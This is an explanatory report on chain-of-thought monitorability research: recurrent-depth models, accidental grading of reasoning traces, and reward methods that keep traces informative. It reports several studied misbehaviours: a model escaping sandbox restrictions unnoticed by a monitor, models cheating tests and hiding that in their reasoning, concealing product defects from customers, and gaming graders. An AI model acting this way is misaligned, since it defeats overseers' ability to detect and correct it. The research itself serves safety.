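A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If a 60-layer network repeats 20 of its layers once, information passes through 80 layers of computation per token, and a result from late in the repeated block can return to the start of the block without the model writing it down. The model can therefore do more reasoning before it needs the visible trace, though long enough reasoning must still pass through the trace if the number of repetitions is limited.

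*The Information* reported just before the release that Astra used the technique, citing an anonymous source (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Researchers worry that developers could extend it until models do most of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

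Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. His figure is good evidence against the strongest fear, since a model with that limit must still write out sufficiently long reasoning. It is weaker evidence that little has changed, because depth alone is a poor measure of how much a model can do before it writes. GPT-4 could do relatively little in a single step, while Astra can solve problems that take a person half an hour.

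Some critics object to recurrence even in small amounts. They want a norm against developers giving up monitorability for performance, and think it will be hard to restore once a leading company has broken it. The dispute is partly between people who had agreed about the danger. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on the monitorability of their models. OpenAI did report on Astra, in more detail than the critics could have obtained from outside, but its disclosure doesn't settle whether it should have made the architectural change.

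OpenAI's two statements about architecture are compatible because they concern different abilities. In the system card, OpenAI was quite confident that architectural changes had not caused the increase in control over traces. The November study concerns capability without chain of thought, which some architectural changes do improve. The second statement is consistent with Astra's gains on tasks with many sequential steps.

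### What training may have added

Better pretraining and greater depth help explain what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written data are more plausible explanations for its ability to fill a reasoning trace with a description of a desk when told to. A model that learns from text by other models might pick up their reasoning habits, including how they respond to instructions about their reasoning. Such text may also discuss monitoring.

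In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki describes another, less direct way that training could shape reasoning. Early reasoning models thought in private and then answered. Newer ones mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Training that shapes the messages could therefore also shape the reasoning around them, even if no reward depends directly on the trace.

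Developers have also accidentally broken the rule against grading reasoning traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that automated graders could read the traces during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence on whether monitorability had suffered. Accidental grading is therefore a risk, but there is little reason to think it was the main cause of Astra's decline in monitorability.

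None of this fully explains why Astra writes shorter reasoning without being asked to. Outcome-based rewards allow short reasoning, and a length penalty would encourage it. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI would need to compare versions of Astra whose training differed in only one respect, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

### Later models and other developers

AISI published a broader assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), on December 2. It found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in a report that May.

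The new estimate of Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics was about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Both figures are higher than those in the system card, and the ratio between them is slightly smaller, at just under seven. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

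The assessment also included less encouraging results for action monitoring. In a simulated environment with weak protections, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its restrictions without alerting an action-only monitor at least three times as often, per attempt, as earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the comparison excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. A newer model from an unnamed developer evaded the monitor less often than Mythos 5.2 but more often than the earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. Action monitors therefore still work in many settings, but Astra's higher scores on OpenAI's tests don't mean that action monitoring is improving in general. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

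Current models are difficult to rank on a single scale. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra and the original Astra in the LessWrong reanalysis come from different benchmarks, so 8 standard deviations isn't necessarily a bigger jump than 6.6. Claude models sometimes reason even when asked not to. The reanalysis excluded Claude models that did so on more than 10% of samples and marked such samples wrong for the rest, which could make those models look less capable than they are. AISI's chart in the Astra system card includes neither Claude nor Gemini models, so it can't show whether Google's Gemini 4 has changed in the same way.

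### Reading activations instead

Pachocki describes trace monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave outside the situations they were trained on, but acknowledges that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He hopes to improve the traces and combine them with monitors that directly access the network's internals. Barlark reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has also pointed to monitors that inspect activations.

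This approach is appealing because a model has to compute a step somewhere even if it doesn't write the step down. Researchers have already recovered some unwritten answers and intermediate values this way. Such a monitor could in principle cover the half-hour of mathematics that Astra does without writing out its reasoning.

Motives are harder to detect than numbers. To train a probe for deliberate underperformance, researchers need examples in which they know the model underperformed on purpose. They can produce these by instructing the model to do so, but such examples may differ from cases where the model underperforms without being told to. A probe can also respond to content that had no effect on the decision, as may have happened with the probes trained on written security analyses. And if developers train a model to satisfy an activation monitor, the model might learn to change its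 activations without changing its behaviour, much as it could learn to write a less suspicious trace.

Outside evaluators would also need access they don't usually have. Ordinary customers see only summaries of Astra's reasoning, and AISI found that these were missing from up to 80% of steps in some long simulated cyber tasks. Activations are even harder to get, since only someone running the model can record them.

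OpenAI has committed not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't specify the limit when it released Astra. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress, and he doesn't think any developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

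## Training that keeps reasoning informative

OpenAI rewarded Astra's outcomes but not its reasoning, and its traces still lost information that monitors needed. Outcome rewards can still produce useful traces if a model needs written steps and the training data lets it discover them. Developers can also reward the trace itself, which is riskier because a model may learn to write whatever scores well. One recent reward favours traces that help predict the model's output. It undid much of the harm in several deliberately damaged models, but it does not reward a model for disclosing what influenced it.

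### Learning to follow a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task that requires a trace. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, then gives a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. If the chains are A → B → C → D and P → Q → R → S and the start is B, the answer is D. The model can write other points first, but the first D or S it writes counts as its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

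If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably solve this task in one step for every chain length. Such a network can compute only what very shallow circuits can. Following a chain is at least as hard as tracking a long series of shuffles of five objects, which those circuits can't do if the conjecture holds. A fixed number of written steps isn't enough either, so the trace has to grow with the chain.

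With a trace, one layer is enough, because the model can look up one link at a time and write C, then D. It can also score almost perfectly by moving back and forth along the right chain for any number of steps. Both methods earn the same reward, so the proof has to show which one training finds.

The model at first steps forward slightly more often than back, and sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose an update lowers the chance of a jump at each step from 10% to 9%. Ignoring backward steps, this raises accuracy from 90.5% to 91.4% when the model starts two steps from the correct end. When it starts 100 steps away, it is right barely more than half the time and the update adds about 0.003 percentage points, so training only on long problems gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

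The theorems show that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward almost every time, from any starting point. The training time this takes grows with the square of the chain length. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's traces stay almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

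Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained larger models on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. Each system's difficulty level reflects how much reasoning the answer requires. The table shows accuracy at the hardest level, which was level 15 for the first model and level 20 for the second.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Model pretrained on easier versions of the task |
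|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Levels 1–10 (first model) or 1–17 (second) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Training only on very easy problems also failed, so the model needed a mixture of difficulties. In 98 of 100 correct solutions to a simpler version with a single chain of variables, the model traced the chain back to a known value and then calculated forward.

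The model in the proof can write only points on the chains, so it cannot write stock phrases or a misleading explanation. The result explains how training with an outcome-based reward can find steps that a model needs, but we can infer little from it about the optional text that monitors often depend on. The proof also assumes that the model starts with some skill for the reward to reinforce, similar to what the expert traces provided in the 40-puzzle study.

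### What a verifier has to write

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained verifier models to check other models' solutions. The verifier writes a trace, labels each step of the solution as right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. The reward depends only on that last judgement. In one example, a solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The verifier writes in its trace that the solution has the rule backwards.

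Let *Z* be the verifier's trace, *Y* the true pattern of right and wrong steps, and *D* whether the solution is correct. *R* is what the network has worked out before it writes anything, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is how often its final judgement is wrong. The information that the trace carries about the steps is at least

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

*H* measures uncertainty in bits, and *H<sub>b</sub>* is the same measure for a yes-or-no event. Suppose that before writing the trace, the network gives a solution even odds of being correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After writing it, the network misjudges the solution 5% of the time (0.29 bits). If knowing which steps are right would still leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the solution, the trace must carry at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits about the steps. If the network could already judge the solution with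 90% confidence before writing, its initial uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits, and the minimum would fall to 0.08.

So the bound weakens when the verifier can judge a solution with little checking, when training fails to make the verifier accurate, or when individual steps don't determine whether the result is right. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may fail to express its knowledge as clear reasoning.

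Even a strong bound guarantees less than it seems to, because a trace can carry information about the steps without identifying which one is wrong. A trace containing only "this solution is wrong somewhere", for example, rules out the possibility that all the steps are right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned something like this. Its judgements of whole solutions improved quickly, but its ability to find the first wrong step peaked early and then declined.

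On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on about 3,200 solutions. On tasks for AI agents, where a failure may come from something the agent never did, the average score rose only from 43.7 to 49.1. Training improved a related model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote a reasoning trace, but by only 0.7 points when it output labels without one.

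### Early gains in monitorability

Reasoning steps can be useful without revealing a hint or a motive, so monitorability has to be measured separately. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracked monitorability over 800 training steps of GRPO in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model distilled from R1. Different runs used mathematics, code, science or instruction-following tasks. In the instruction-following tasks, a program checks whether a response obeys the constraints in its prompt. The team mostly used planted hints to test monitorability and scored the monitor with g-mean², where a perfect score is 1. The table averages the scores of both models on science, code and general questions.

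| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column shows the best early score, and a later score counts as a gain only if it is higher. That exaggerates the contrast between early and late training, but it doesn't explain why the mixed data did best later on.

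The team then took models trained on everything except instruction following and trained them for 600 steps on instruction-following data. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without that data, and the smaller model's was 0.566, compared with 0.420. These models had 1,200 steps of training in total instead of 800, but the small late gains elsewhere suggest that extra training wasn't the main reason for the higher scores.

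Better performance didn't reliably bring better monitorability. The smaller model became easier to monitor after training on instruction following alone, but substantially worse at other tasks. Monitorability also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. The smaller model's average reached 0.39 after training on mathematics problems it usually solved, but only 0.21 after training on ones it usually failed. This fits the chain proof, since a reward the model rarely earns can't shape its traces much.

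The gains may not mean that answers depended more on the reasoning. Monitorability tended to be higher when the trace and the answer both paid more attention to the prompt, and when the answer paid less attention to the trace. Because the researchers put the hints in the prompt, a model that pays more attention to the prompt may simply mention more of them. The researchers also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly rose and fell with monitorability, which suggests that its traces did become more closely tied to its answers. The results for the smaller model were less consistent.

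Instruction-following data could also have a downside if it teaches models to control their traces, as may have happened with Astra. The study didn't test for this.

### Rewards that agree or conflict

Adding a reward for the reasoning trace can make the trace more informative, less informative or change it little, depending on what earns the reward for the answer. The answer reward reinforces whatever computation produces high-scoring answers, while the trace reward reinforces certain wording. The two rewards conflict if a trace that describes that computation can't also score well.

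Suppose a coding model can pass its tests only by cheating, and a monitor penalizes any mention of cheating in its reasoning. To pass the tests and avoid the penalty, the model has to cheat while writing about something else. If the model were instead rewarded for reasoning in capital letters, it could write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE TESTS" and still earn both rewards, so the two rewards would be unrelated. In a mathematics problem, a reward for correct intermediate steps is aligned with the reward for a correct answer, because writing those steps helps the model get the answer.

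This distinction correctly predicted the results of training on two tasks, planting backdoors in code and tracking coin flips. Conflicting rewards made the traces much harder to monitor, while unrelated and agreeing rewards did not. On the coin task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations so short that a reader couldn't tell what they referred to. The models also had more difficulty optimizing the conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce hidden reasoning failed.

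A developer can use this before training begins only if they know how the model might earn the answer reward. If the coding tests had no loophole, the penalty on mentioning cheating would not conflict with that reward. But it becomes harmful once the model finds a loophole the developer missed.

The distinction also assumes that the important computation happens in the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found traces becoming misleading with no reward on the trace at all. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. The model learned to write plausible reasoning, often with correct steps, and then give a negative answer. A model can put a minus sign in front of a number without reasoning about it, so the cheat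 never had to pass through the trace. (The system prompt hinted at the loophole, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found it alone.)

### How much a trace says about the output

Anwar and colleagues measure the connection between trace and output with conditional mutual information. For prompt *X*, trace *Z* and output *O*,

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=H(O\mid X)-H(O\mid X,Z)$$

The conditional mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt, measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs: an honest one with a loop, an honest one with a lookup table, a cheating one with a loop, or a cheating one with a lookup table. Before reading the trace, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the output. If the trace contains "I'll use a loop", two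 programs remain possible, so the trace gives 1 bit of information about the output.

That bit doesn't help a monitor detect cheating, because one of the two remaining programs cheats and the other doesn't. If *Y* is the property the monitor checks, here whether the program cheats, then the trace's total information about the output is its information about *Y*, written *I*(*Y*;*Z*|*X*), plus its information about the rest of the output once *Y* is known. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 1 bit. If the total is zero, both parts must be zero, so a trace that carries no information about the output can't help a monitor detect any property of that output. Mutual information between the trace and the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A trace can add at most √(2*I*(*Y*;*Z*|*X*)) to the accuracy of an ideal monitor, with information measured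 in nats instead of bits.

Mutual information between the trace and the output is necessary for an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how the model behaves, but not always for a real one. If a model cheats in the same way every time, its output has no uncertainty, so a trace that reads "Let's hack" has zero mutual information with it. That trace would still be very useful to a real monitor that didn't know how the model behaves.

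Real monitors also make two kinds of mistake. They may mispredict what the model will do after a given trace, or predict it correctly but fail to identify it as cheating. Using the model to monitor itself removes the first kind, because the same model makes the prediction and produces the behavior, but it can still fail to identify that behavior as cheating.

### Rewarding the connection

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use mutual information as the reward in a separate stage of training. The model writes *n* traces and outputs for each prompt. The reward for trace *i* depends on how much more likely its output is after that trace than after a typical one:

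$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

Here π is the model's probability and |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of the output. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other traces. The average of the four is 0.3, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had probability 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

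The team caps the reward for the most informative traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without that penalty, a model could raise its score by inventing a code, for example by making "let me think" mean one program and "let me see" another.

The method was first tested on the length-penalized GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces had become slightly less complete and readable. On graduate-level science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the average loss in completeness and readability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered 24% and kept 73%. This is the weakest evidence for the method, because the original loss was small and simply rewarding longer traces did about as well.

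A coding model trained to evade a monitor provides better evidence. It often wrote programs that passed two visible tests but failed a hidden one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that passed every test | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The share of programs with cheats that the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17%. A model rewarded for longer traces wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats.

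Most of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more honest traces. The model more often wrote traces that already led it to correct programs. Honesty was not rewarded directly, but training may have discouraged cheating because a program written to fit two known tests looks much the same whatever reasoning came before it, and so earns little reward. If so, the same reward might not discourage a cheat that varied with the trace.

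In a third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers. Some of the documents described a monitor that would punish reasoning about hiding defects. The new training cut explicit denials of a defect from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share of denials that the monitor detected from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The team also trained a 7B model distilled from R1 that nobody had deliberately damaged. The table shows how accurately a monitor and an activation probe predicted from part of a trace whether the response to a harmful request would be safe. Accuracy weights safe and unsafe responses equally, so guessing would score 50%.

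| Test | Monitor accuracy | Probe accuracy | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% | 25.7% → 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% | 31.1% → 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% | 21.9% → 22.8% |

Traces got slightly shorter on all three, so length can't explain the gains. The evidence that undamaged models relied more on their reasoning was weaker. On the science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of its answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

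### Whether the reward teaches appearances

Any reward on a trace may teach a model only to look transparent, much as OpenAI found that strong supervision of traces can teach models to hide their intent.

Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward involves no monitor, so training doesn't give the model a particular monitor to fool. The model also can't score well just by repeating its answer in the trace if it would have given that answer after any of its traces. When the team deleted copied answers from the traces, the gains in monitorability hardly changed. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its traces, and they haven't established whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

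In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tested directly for gaming by telling GPT-OSS-120B that its grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the mutual information score rose by about a quarter. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward. But the increase in repeated answers suggests that a model changes its style when it knows what the grader rewards. Models such as o3, which already reason about who might be grading them, may do this with less prompting.

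The theory is also limited to properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats, and does not cover the reasons behind it. Even with honest optimization, a trace like those in the thyroid study could predict the diagnosis perfectly and earn a high reward without including the patient's sex as a reason.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI's accidental grading of traces shows how hard it can be to check for slight damage. According to Redwood Research's review, OpenAI built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of the training attempts.

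OpenAI gave two main reasons to think this did little harm. Letting the graders see the traces had no easily measured effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised about deploying the models.

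The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare remarks. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marks it down only then. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its average monitorability stayed the same. Its traces might still reveal a harmful action, but developers would lose early evidence of its goals. The reviewer puts the probability of this general kind of suppression at roughly 3%.

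OpenAI also ran experiments that put varying amounts of pressure on reasoning traces without changing them. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. The reviewer finds this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, but notes that rare admissions might respond differently to pressure.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's traces.

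Keeping graders away from traces wouldn't remove all the pressure on them. Redwood Research points out that imitating earlier models and training on outputs could matter more than the accidental grading did. Both practices may also have affected Astra's traces.

The reviewer wants OpenAI to run experiments on rare admissions. One way would be to teach a model to mention a harmless but unusual goal once in a thousand traces, then train it with a grader that penalizes the remark and count how often it still appears. Researchers could run the same experiment with the mutual information reward. That reward would give no credit for a remark unrelated to the output, so training might preserve the remark or displace it, and the published averages can't show which.
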